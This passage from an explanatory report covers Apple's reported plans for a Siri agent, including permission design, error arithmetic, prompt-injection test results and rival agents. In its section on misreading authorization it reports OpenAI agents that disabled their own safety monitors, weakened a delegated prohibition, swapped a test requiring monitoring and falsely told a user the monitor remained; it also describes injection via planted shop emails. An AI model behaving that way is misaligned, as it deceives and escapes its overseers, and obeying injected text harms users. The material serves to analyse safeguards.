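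Viticci nevertheless wrote on 4 November, four days before the newsletter, that he was "very confident" that Apple was building a Siri agent for iOS 28. He argued that Apple could not have expanded Siri AI so much within two months of its release without a flexible system underneath. His argument supports what Ternus had told analysts two days earlier about Siri's architecture. It is better evidence that Apple could build an agent than that it will have one ready for iOS 28, because Siri still lacks the part that keeps a task going, and iOS 27.3 doesn't test that part.

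An agent built on App Intents would also be able to do only what developers allow. A shop that wants customers to browse its app and see its offers has little reason to declare an action that bypasses them. For such apps, Apple would need to have Siri operate the screen or a web page instead.

### When users will get it

Gurman expects the new actions in Apple's own apps to reach all users as early as December 2026, according to Rechsteiner. Other companies' apps would follow in spring 2027 as part of a "preview". This fits Apple's timetable for developers, who can test their apps with Siri AI internally now and submit them to the App Store in spring, as Levytam reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026).

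Gurman's predicted dates for Siri have not always been right, but this forecast is safer than most because the software already exists and had reached its second beta by 17 November. The spring date is harder to judge because it depends partly on outside developers, and because Apple might still call the feature a preview when ordinary users get it, as it released Siri AI with a beta label.

The hardware, language and regional limits on Siri AI still apply, so "all users" also needs qualification. Levytam also lists daily limits on AI use among the changes in the second beta. If those limits cover app actions, a request like the one about sneakers could use more of the allowance than a simple question.

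Apple (2026) said in June that developers in the European Union would not be able to test Siri AI features for their apps on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Rui Carmo, who as far as he knew would not be able to use Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU, called the November announcement "vaguely insulting". Siri AI does work on Macs in the EU, so developers there can presumably test their actions and skills in the macOS 27.3 beta, but not on the iPhone, which most of their customers use.

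## What Apple plans for a Siri agent

In November 2026, Apple posted job listings for people to build an agent, though it has not announced one. The listings are the best evidence of its plans because Apple wrote them. Almost everything more specific, including the connection with Siri and the date, comes from Gurman's unnamed sources.

### The November job listings

Apple added the listings to its website in the week of 16 November, and Bloomberg reported them on the 19th. Apple wants a manager to lead work on an agent that can "use a computer the way a capable person does", according to a listing quoted in The Straits Times' *Apple develops AI agent for apps, web and coding* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. MacDailyNews' *Apple posts job listings seeking engineers to develop autonomous AI agent* (2026) gives the job title as "Senior Engineering Manager, Agentic AI – Proactive".

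The listing describes several ways for the agent to act:

- It browses the web.
- It works across apps.
- It runs commands in a command line, the text window in which programmers control a computer by typing.
- It writes and debugs code.
- It calls services through programming interfaces, which let one piece of software request data or work from another.

The agent would plan a multi-step task and choose a tool for each step. In the refund case, it might find the shop's email in Mail, look up the return on the shop's website and write a few lines of code to search a year of bank statements for $120.

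It would also "coordinate specialized subagents along the way". A subagent is an agent that does one part of a larger job for another agent. One subagent could read the shop's emails and another could look for the payment, while the main agent decides whether to write to the shop. Each would have less to read, and Apple could give each less access, since the one that reads emails doesn't need to see the bank account. But mistakes can arise whenever one agent passes its findings to another.

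Washenko (2026), in *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent*, quotes Apple as wanting these tools to be "capable, reliable and safe". Apple explains safety most fully. According to the listing, agents that run code, use a person's credentials and act for that person need "strong permission models, sandboxing and transparency". For the refund, a permission model might let the agent look at payments but not make any. Transparency might mean a record showing the shopper that the agent wrote to the shop on the eleventh day.

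The Straits Times describes sandboxing as a way for engineers to test software without letting it reach other systems. In a finished agent, a sandbox would also confine the code the agent writes for itself. A program the agent wrote to search bank statements could then read the statements but not the shopper's photos.

All of this comes from Apple's own job listing, not from unnamed sources. But the listing is also meant to attract senior engineers, and companies sometimes hire for products they never release. Apple says it already has a team building the "foundation for that future" and wants the new manager to "make it real". That wording is consistent with the account of Bloomberg's sources, who say the work is at an early stage. A manager who starts in early 2027 would have less than a year to meet the earliest reported date.

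Meta's shares fell nearly 2% in late trading after Bloomberg's report, and Anthropic's fell more than 3%. Apple's spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

### Apple was hiring for agents before Ternus took over

Apple's *Software Engineering Manager* (2026), a job listing from 15 May, is for a role in a group called Apple OS Agentic Infrastructure. Judging by its name, the group builds the parts of Apple's operating systems that agents will depend on. Apple's *Senior Engineering Manager, Agentic AI & Intelligent Reasoning* (2026), listed on 4 August, is for a role in the AI, Search & Knowledge Platforms team, which builds the technology behind Siri, Apple Intelligence, Spotlight and Safari.

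Both dates fall before Ternus became chief executive, and at least the operating-system group presumably reports to Federighi. So if Ternus did press Federighi for an agent in the autumn, he was asking him to speed up work Apple had already begun hiring for, despite Federighi's reported skepticism.

Apple has also looked for a manager to build agentic systems that run in the cloud. *Senior Software Engineering Manager, Agentic Infrastructure* is a job listing from the team that provides the server software for Apple Intelligence, and the role includes the core design of those systems and tools for developers. Servers would be useful for a standing task because they can keep working while the phone is off. But because Private Cloud Compute keeps nothing between requests, the agent would have to fetch its notes each time it resumed work. The listing might not be for a consumer product, though,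 since Apple could also use cloud agents for its own engineers.

### The Siri that Gurman describes

The listings cover what the agent could do on a computer, while Gurman's newsletter of 8 November describes how Siri would behave. According to MacDailyNews' summary of the newsletter, *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), Siri would take on ongoing jobs, remember what the user wants and work toward it in the background, figuring out the steps in between by itself. Apple reportedly wants Siri to come closer to rival agents such as Dots, Muse and Grok Bot.

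MacDailyNews gives three examples of what the plan "could mean" for standing tasks: tracking a refund, watching a project for updates and putting together a weekly summary. Apple has not promised any of these, and it's unclear whether the examples come from Gurman or from MacDailyNews itself.

The summaries also differ on how settled the plan is. MacDailyNews calls it "exploratory", while Rechsteiner reports that the form of the agent is still open and that Apple may not pursue the plans at all. The job listings make it less likely that Apple will drop agents altogether, since it is unlikely to advertise for a senior manager two weeks before giving up on them. But Apple could still abandon the idea of Siri working in the background for days and have the people it hires work on something narrower.

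### When it might arrive

According to MacDailyNews, Gurman wrote in his newsletter that Siri could begin to change "as early as next year". Eleven days later, Bloomberg reported in its story on the listings that Apple had considered introducing the agent as soon as the end of 2027. By early December, *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026) was giving late 2027 as the earliest date.

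The dates are compatible, because the end of 2027 is "next year" for someone writing in November 2026. The later wording is the better guide because it is narrower, and it makes a spring release look unlikely. But it gives only an earliest date. Nobody has reported that Apple expects to finish by then, and the reported dates for Siri have tended to slip.

MacDailyNews puts the agent "in iOS 28" in its headline, but the article only links the effort to changes in how Apple is developing that system. iOS 28 should reach the public in September 2027, so a release at the end of that year would probably come in a later update. Apple has also added languages to Siri AI in stages.

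Even if Apple meets the date, users may get only part of what Gurman describes. MacDailyNews describes Apple as beginning to shift Siri toward this approach, so the first release might handle a few kinds of standing task in Apple's own apps. Handling the refund, which needs a bank and a shop to cooperate, might come a year or more later.

### Are the two agents the same product?

The passages Bloomberg quotes from the November listing do not mention Siri, but *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (Pandey, 2026) treats the listed agent as Siri. Washenko's headline is more carefully worded, calling it Apple's "own AI agent".

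There are good reasons to connect the job listings to Apple's plans for Siri. The Straits Times presents the listings as fresh evidence of the Siri plans that Bloomberg had reported earlier in the month. The August job was on the Siri team. The word "Proactive" in the November title suits an assistant that doesn't wait for a request, although it could equally describe one that makes timely suggestions.

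However, the listed tools for debugging code and running commands would make more sense on a Mac, where software developers already use agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Someone waiting for a refund doesn't need an agent that debugs code, and Apple gives iPhone owners no command line. An Apple agent for the Mac could succeed with programmers while Siri on the iPhone still acted only when asked.

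Apple will most likely build one foundation and use it in more than one product. The same planner could write code for a programmer on the Mac and look for a payment on the iPhone, with different tools and permissions on each. If so, the end of 2027 might be the date for the first product that uses the foundation, which may not be Siri on the iPhone.

Apple has discussed another idea, separate from both. Gurman reported in his 6 December newsletter, according to Quintet, that the company was considering an App Store for other companies' agents. Downloading an app might also install an agent from the same developer, as some iPhone apps already include Messages extensions. Gurman does not say whether such an agent would communicate with Siri. If it did, the bank's agent could act as a subagent for the refund and look for the $120, so Siri wouldn't have to navigate the bank's app.

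### App actions or the screen

A Siri agent could look for the payment in two ways. It could call an action such as Find Payment, if the bank's developers have declared one through App Intents. Or it could use the bank's app by reading the screen and tapping buttons, which is called computer use. Apple wants to develop "general-purpose computer-use agents", according to the November listing. It also wants the agent to choose a tool for each step, so it probably intends to combine the two methods.

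Computer use is the only way for an agent to reach apps and websites whose owners haven't built support for it. When Anthropic introduced the technique, the technology magazine New Atlas reported that developers had until then built special tools to suit their models, whereas Anthropic wanted its model Claude to use existing software as a person would. In a demonstration that New Atlas describes, a researcher asked Claude to arrange a sunrise hike near the Golden Gate Bridge. Without a tool built for planning hikes, Claude used a browser to look up the sunrise time, trails and travel time, then added an entry to a calendar.

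App Intents has a narrower reach because it works only in apps whose developers take part. Rechsteiner cites 9to5Mac's view that the framework could give Apple an advantage over other makers of agents, and in those apps it could. But a small shop may have no app, so the agent would have to use the shop's website, where it could get stuck on a login page or a test meant to keep bots out.

Declared actions, where they exist, are usually more reliable than using the screen. Find Payment still works after the bank redesigns its app, as long as the action stays the same. An agent using the screen can misread a number, tap the wrong row or run into an unexpected pop-up. The model can still make mistakes with declared actions, such as choosing the wrong one or passing in the wrong dates, but it has fewer chances to.

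Find Payment is also better for privacy, because the bank's developers decide what it returns. They might give Siri the date, sender and amount of one payment. An agent looking for the same payment on the screen would probably see the account balance and everything else the shopper had bought that week. It might also see a private message if a notification appeared. If the model that reads the screen runs on Apple's servers, these images would leave the phone, though Apple promises not to keep them.

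With a declared action, a bank can require the user to approve a transfer before it goes through. An agent that operates the screen might press the "Confirm" button itself unless Apple designs it to stop there.

Apple already makes users do a lot of work to give other companies' agents this kind of control. In the macOS 27.3 beta, turning on computer use in ChatGPT takes 14 steps, up from four, according to The Straits Times. Few people would finish a setup that long for Apple's own agent, so Apple will have to find a shorter one that it still considers safe.

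If the agent spends two minutes tapping through the bank's app on a phone, the shopper also can't use the screen for anything else. Apple could let the agent operate apps out of sight or use a browser on a server, but a server would need the shopper's login. A declared action can work without taking over the screen, so it is better suited to a task that runs in the background for two weeks.

For most standing tasks, it makes sense for the agent to use a declared action if one exists and the screen otherwise. This also gives Apple a reason to get as many developers as possible to adopt App Intents before the agent arrives.

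### How small errors add up

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time is less reliable over a whole task, because most tasks take more than one step. The refund takes about ten: find the shop's email, note the promised date, check the account, write to the shop, read the reply, find the photo of the postal receipt, send it, read the answer, check the account, and check it again two days later.

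If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. For a ten-step refund with a 95% chance of success at each step, that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the agent would make a mistake in about four refunds out of ten. At 99% per step, it would complete about 90% of refunds without a mistake.

| Success rate of each step | All of 10 steps succeed | All of 20 steps succeed | All of 50 steps succeed |
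|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

The choice between app actions and computer use matters because more steps make failure more likely. Checking the account takes one step with Find Payment, but might take eight on the screen: open the app, sign in, choose the account, open the search, type the amount, set the dates, start the search and read the result. The refund involves three such checks, so using the screen would increase the total from ten steps to 31. Even if each step is 99% reliable, the chance of completing all of them falls from 90% to 73%.

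Real failures are correlated. If the agent misunderstands the shop's email at the start, it may get every later step wrong for the same reason. The same number of mistakes then falls on fewer tasks, so more tasks finish without error than the formula predicts. But retrying helps less, because an agent that misunderstood the email once will probably misunderstand it again.

The formula also leaves out the agent's ability to catch and retry its own failures. Suppose each step is 95% reliable, and the agent notices four out of five failures and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 60% to 89%. An engineer may therefore improve reliability more by teaching the agent to notice mistakes than by making its first attempt slightly better.

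This works only for steps that the agent can repeat harmlessly, such as searching the mail or reopening the bank's app. It can't unsend a rude email to the shop or count on taking back an accepted voucher, so it has to get those steps right the first time or ask the shopper.

Early tests of computer use showed how hard it is for agents to complete whole tasks. When OpenAI introduced its Computer-Using Agent in 2025, the system completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary work on a full computer. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* also reports two tests on websites, in which the system completed 58.1% of tasks on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager. These scores are for whole tasks, so they already include the errors that accumulate across steps. If every task had taken ten independent steps, a score of 38.1% would mean that each step worked about 91% of the time, and a score of 87%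 nearly 99%. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

Later that year, yusu wrote in *Computer Use* that such agents were still "far from practical use", even though AI models had just reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That judgment was soon out of date. By November 2026, ChatGPT and Muse could control a Mac, Google had added the same ability to Gemini on the day Bloomberg reported Apple's listings, and Muse was the second most popular free app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI's 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what an Apple agent could do at the end of 2027, when the underlying models will have had two more years to improve.

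The arithmetic is still a reason to start with modest tasks. To compile a weekly summary, Siri would mostly have to read, and it could repeat any step that failed. At worst, the summary would probably leave something out. Watching a project is a little harder, because Siri would have to decide which changes are worth interrupting the user for. The refund is the hardest of MacDailyNews' three examples, because Siri would have to write to a stranger in the shopper's name and might have to make decisions about money. If Apple releases only a few agent functions at first, it would have good reason to leave refunds until later.

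## The risks of a phone agent and Apple's safeguards

A wrong answer from Siri AI does the shopper little harm, but an agent that misreads the shop's email may close the case, accept a voucher or send a document to the wrong person. The shopper may not find out until days later.

On a phone, the damage can also spread from one account to another. Password reset links for most other accounts go to the user's email, so whoever controls the email can often take over the rest. Login codes arrive in Messages, where an agent can also write to friends and relatives who trust the sender. If the agent has access to payments, a mistake can lose the user money, and location data reveal where the user lives and when nobody is at home. The refund requires only some of this access, but an agent with many standing tasks would eventually have a reason to use all of it.

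Anthropic describes two sources of risk for browser agents. Any page, advertisement or embedded document can contain malicious instructions, and the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit, such as filling in forms and downloading files. A phone agent that reads mail from strangers faces the same risks. It can also go wrong without an attacker, by misunderstanding what the user authorized or making an irreversible mistake.

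### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in a message, page or file that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives a user's request, Apple's rules and a shop's email together as text, and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only information. Developers train models to make that distinction, but training is a weaker barrier than the one an operating system puts between two apps.

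In the refund case, the agent is waiting for an email from the shop, so it will probably also read one from somebody pretending to be the shop. An attacker needs only the shopper's email address to send such an email, which might tell the agent to forward other messages or change where the refund goes. A person could fall for some of this too, but the agent may read the email while the shopper is asleep, and the instructions may be in text that the shopper would never see on the screen.

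*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and agents that call tools. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model was hijacked at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the attacks best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. Both models are from 2025.

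A real attacker can try more than once, so laboratories also report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, gives this figure for a benchmark of 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder gives Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts. VentureBeat reports an earlier Anthropic test from February 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated software through its screen.

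| Agent | Test | Attempts | Success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models from several companies | Public competition | 1 | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Operating a screen | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
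| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The newer models are clearly harder to hijack. The table is less useful for ranking the companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks.

The setting can matter as much as the model. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts, even without safeguards. This is another reason for Siri to call an app's declared actions where it can. Find Payment returns only a few details, so an attacker has little room for instructions, although the sender of a payment can usually write a reference line. If Siri reads the screen instead, it may encounter text from anyone.

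OpenAI's test of Dots, its always-on agents, comes closest to the refund case. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. This is a very good result, but even if the true chance of a failure were 3% per run, all 100 runs would be clean about one time in twenty. Human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its rules in response, and says the remaining attacks typically required a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

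Even a tiny failure rate matters when so many people use iPhones. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. If ten million phones each received one email as sophisticated as those attacks, an agent with the same failure rate would follow the malicious instructions on about 21,000 phones. Most malicious email is cruder than the attacks in such tests, so the real number would be lower, but an attacker who finds an email that works can send it widely.

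None of these tests included Siri AI. Apple built its current models with Google, but the competition result for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show how they would perform, since that model is more than a year older. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which suggests how much good training could help Apple. The same article reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever solve prompt injection completely.

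### Misreading what the user authorized

Suppose the shopper tells the agent, "Get my $120 back." That instruction could cover sending a polite email. It might or might not cover accepting a voucher, threatening the shop with a bad review or disputing the charge with the bank. All of these serve the goal in some sense, and an agent built to persist will look for other options when the first one fails.

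OpenAI disclosed two cases of such overreach on 20 October 2026, both involving agents doing routine programming work inside the company. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives the most detail.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first case to 3 October. A researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from employees' feedback in the workplace chat app Slack, and told it not to post anything there while it searched. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent concluded that this rule didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the alerts turned off, so the monitor kept recording problems but notified nobody. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

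OpenAI discovered the second case three days later. A user had asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When the first agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that rule, saying only to monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code. The agent and the subagent both took this as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required no monitoring. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent falsely said it was still there.

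OpenAI has suggested this may be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. It has since updated a separate reviewing system to block attempts to disable the monitor.

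The same thing could happen with a refund. A shopper might tell the agent, "Don't message me while I'm at work." If the shop then offers a voucher that expires at five o'clock, the agent might treat that instruction as permission to accept without asking. If a subagent writes the emails, it may know only what the main agent passed on, and the main agent may have changed the shopper's instruction from "no vouchers" to "prefer cash".

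The second case also shows why a written rule is a weak limit on delegated authority. The agent had received a clear prohibition, but the prohibition stopped working when one agent passed the work to another. A limit that the phone enforces from outside the model is safer. If the bank lets Siri find payments but not make them, Siri can't make one however it interprets the shopper's words. The false denial is a reason to keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent doesn't write.

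Long use may make this kind of failure more common. OpenAI gave Dots an initial task, then five or ten related tasks and a final one, often changing what the agent was allowed to do without explicitly stating the change. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations. In a different test, Dots responded correctly all 17 times when their permissions changed explicitly partway through a task. Agents therefore seem to respect explicit changes better than boundaries they have to infer. This is a good reason for Siri to ask the shopper about vouchers at the start.

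### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still pick the wrong photo. Showing the shopper a passport instead of the postal receipt does no harm, but if the agent emails the passport to the shop, the shopper can only ask the shop to delete it.

Monitoring may not prevent this sort of mistake. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

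Apple could also build in a delay. Its Mail app already lets users cancel an email for a few seconds after they press Send. An agent working on a refund that takes two weeks could hold each message for an hour and notify the shopper, with little effect on the task. A delay wouldn't work as well for booking the last table in a restaurant.

### The new warnings on the Mac

Apple has already tightened its rules for other companies' agents on the Mac. On 2 October it announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a setting that lets an app read almost everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026) links the announcement to privacy concerns about Muse and Dots. In the notice, reproduced in Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026), Apple wrote that the risks of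 such access would grow as agents become more capable, and that it would require "very explicit user action".

The new controls arrived on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. They apply when a user tries to give an app Full Disk Access or System & App Protection Override, a permission that lets one app control others. The second matters more for computer use. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes 9to5Mac's explanation that macOS 27.2 had a single switch for control of the whole Mac. In the new version, a user can let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages.

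Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes how a user grants full access to the disk:

1. The user opens System Settings, clicks a plus sign and finds the app.
2. The Mac offers "Choose Folders" as the default. The user has to click "Bypass System Protections" to go further.
3. A warning lists the types of data the app could reach, each with its own red OK button, and the user has to click every one.
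4. The button that turns on Full Disk Access now becomes available.
5. The user enters a password and confirms the change.

The screen for letting an app control other apps similarly warns that it can "Control your entire Mac and all apps". Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, quotes the list of powers that Apple expects the user to confirm one by one. They include the ability to delete and export all data, view hidden photos, browse websites as the user, and "Monitor Everything You Do". A blue indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Users can also make an app ask every time it needs access.

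These rules affect ordinary utilities as well as AI apps, though developers of backup software and assistive tools can apply to Apple for an easier route. Permissions users granted earlier remain in effect, so someone who gave an agent full access in September won't have to approve it again.

The security case for the change is strong, mainly because the permissions are narrower. If a malicious email hijacks an agent that can control only Mail, the attacker still can't use it to open Messages. The same limit reduces the damage from a misunderstanding or mistake. The warnings are a more doubtful protection, since people learn to click through them, but they do address Ternus's point that users should understand what they are letting an agent access. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, thinks they might even help Apple's competitors, because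 people who distrust Meta or OpenAI could try those companies' agents on a few folders.

Apple has kept adjusting the design. In November, Tsai complained that an app had no way to tell the Mac which folders it needed, so its developer had to explain the settings to each user. By 4 December, Apple had added Private Folders, which lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk, as Pandey (2026) reported in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*.

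### Does Apple hold Siri to the same rules?

The main objection is that Siri AI doesn't have to go through the same permission screens as its competitors. Viticci notes that it has comparable access to the user's data but doesn't even appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access. Heer points out that on the current macOS, Siri can access an app unless the user excludes it, whereas a competitor starts with no access and has to ask. Enabling computer use in ChatGPT takes 14 steps, so some people will give up and use whatever Apple provides.

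Some AI companies and users see the change as an attempt to slow down competitors, according to The Straits Times. The US Justice Department has already sued Apple for blocking other companies' access to features and hardware. Heer doesn't believe Apple is trying to protect Siri, but he argues that Siri was poor for a decade partly because nobody could compete with it on Apple's devices.

Developers complain about the number of alerts. Peter Steinberger wanted fewer, so that agents could work on a Mac without constant supervision, but he got more. He still can't leave an agent to build apps unattended, even though he uses a Mac with no personal data on it.

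Apple can reasonably say that its customers already trust it with their data, and that it knows more about how Siri works than about how Muse does. That justifies different treatment on privacy, but not an exemption for a Siri agent that acts on its own, because it could misread an email as easily as a competitor's agent could. Apple has not announced what permissions the agent would need. If users could limit Siri to Mail and the bank's app in the same settings panel, the objection would be much weaker.

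### What on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute protect

Apple's other safeguards concern where the data go. A model that runs on the phone can read the shopper's mail and bank records without sending them to a server, where a breach could expose them.

Larger models run on Private Cloud Compute, where Apple promises not to keep personal data. When Apple introduced the system in 2024, it said the phone encrypts each request so that only servers the phone has checked can read it. Apple also publishes the servers' software, and phones don't send data to a server whose software isn't on the public list. Users of most cloud services have to trust the company about much of this.

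These protections prevent Apple, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its servers from reading the request, but they don't control what the agent does with the answer. If a false email fooled the agent into sending the shopper's bank statement to a stranger, the statement would leave through Mail, in a message the agent had permission to send. This could happen even if Private Cloud Compute worked as Apple promised, whether the model ran entirely on the phone or on a server that deleted everything a second later.

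Apple's privacy protections may make oversight harder. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra whenever it uses tools, so it may notice when an agent goes wrong. Apple has promised that it can't see what happens on its servers. It could run an automatic monitor on the phone, or on the server before the data are deleted, but its engineers couldn't study a failure afterwards unless the user chose to share it. Apple might learn about a common mistake later than a company that keeps records.

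### How often should the agent ask?

OpenAI has measured how much confirmation helps. It gave its models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and browsing software, with instructions ambiguous enough to make mistakes likely. Some runs included a policy that told the model when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The better model needed the policy less, but neither became completely safe, presumably partly because a model has to recognize that a situation calls for approval before it can ask.

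More frequent confirmation prompts would catch more mistakes only if people read them. If a refund takes ten steps and the agent asks for confirmation at each one, the shopper saves little work and will probably start approving without looking. Heer makes a similar point about the Mac in a later post that Tsai quotes. Users may stop taking alarming permission screens seriously if a small utility that mutes the microphone during typing needs the same ones as a powerful agent.

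A user who approves steps one at a time can also miss the harm they do in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model in response to failures that its earlier tests had missed. In one of its examples, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The shopper might likewise let the agent open a bank statement, save it as a file and reply to the shop, without realizing that the reply will include the statement. A useful confirmation would therefore describe the result: "Send your November bank statement to the shop?"

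For the refund, Apple could use rules like these:

| Action | What a mistake would cost | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mail or check the account | A little time | Never, once the shopper has allowed access |
| Write to the shop about this order | An email the agent can't take back | Before the first message |
| Send a photo or document | A stranger has private information | Every time, showing the file and the recipient |
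| Accept a voucher or dispute the charge | Money, or the right to a refund | Every time |

Under these rules, the shopper would answer two questions in a typical refund, one about the first email and one about the photo of the postal receipt. The agent would do the searching, waiting and remembering, which is most of the work. Federighi's reported caution would be a reason for Apple to start with stricter rules and relax them once it knows how often users reject the agent's proposals.

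The right balance between approving a purchase or request in advance and having the agent ask first depends on how long the task can wait. An agent buying concert tickets may lose them while it waits for an answer, so the user has good reason to approve a seat and a maximum price in advance. A refund can wait longer. If the agent needs approval at three in the morning and the shopper answers at breakfast, a two-week case is delayed by only a few hours.

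## The rival agents: Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Grok Bot

iPhone owners can already use another company's agent to handle the refund. Apple reportedly wants Siri to match three of these agents. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot came out first, on 11 August 2026, and Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots followed within seven weeks. All three do most of their work in the cloud, so they can keep working while the user's phone is off.

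### Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. People message it much as they would a friend, in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can name the agent, create an avatar for it and change how it communicates. Meta says most of what people need is free, and it sells subscriptions to those who want more.

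At launch the agent ran on Muse Spark, a model Meta had updated six days earlier. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the new version "very competitive with frontier models" and said it would help with personal agents.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says the agent helps the user turn a goal into a plan, works on the plan by itself, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. The machine has its own browser, so Muse can fill in forms on ordinary websites after the user has closed the app. For the refund, it could read the shop's emails if the shopper had connected a mail account, and open the returns page in its browser. Meta also expects people to have Muse negotiate for them, for example to lower a bill,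 which is similar to arguing with a shop over a voucher.

Muse uses what it has learned about the user to make unprompted suggestions. In Meta's examples, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or recall a friend's dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Users can tell it to forget specific things.

### Restaurants, travel and the news

The Straits Times calls Muse a "breakout success" and says it caught consumers' attention by making restaurant reservations, booking travel and preparing news briefings.

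Muse can book a table for six from a single message. It can find a free evening in the user's calendar, if the user has connected one, check its memory for which guests are vegetarian, and use a browser to find a restaurant and fill in the booking form. Doing this by hand isn't hard, but it usually means switching between several apps.

Booking travel also involves a payment. Muse can pay through Link, a service from Stripe, the payments company. Link generates a card number that works only once, so the user's real card details stay hidden. It also covers eligible purchases against loss and damage and guarantees returns. The shopper might not have had to chase a refund if they had bought the boots through Link.

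Preparing a news briefing doesn't involve filling in forms or making payments, but the user wants a new one every morning. An agent that starts by itself saves the user from asking each time.

On launch day, Ortutay (2026) wondered in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* whether people would use Muse. People have at least downloaded it, and by 19 November it had long ranked second among free apps in Apple's App Store, behind TikTok, with ChatGPT and Claude also in the top five. A chart position doesn't show how many users an app has, however, and it is weak evidence of how many people still use the app a month later.

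Price probably explains much of the difference between Muse and the other two agents. When Muse was climbing the chart, an individual needed a plan costing at least $100 a month to get a Dot, and Grok Bot was open only to subscribers. Muse is also easy for a beginner to start using, by sending it a message in WhatsApp.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta could earn money this way from restaurant and travel bookings, but it would earn nothing from a refund and might even lose its share of the original sale. This doesn't mean Muse would do less to get refunds, but users have reason to watch whether it recommends purchases too readily.

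### Muse's safeguards and what critics say

Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. The user decides how much access to give it to each connected app, so it might be allowed to read mail but not send it. Muse also keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do. The plans may be more useful than the history, since a user could see on Monday that Muse plans to write to a shop on Thursday.

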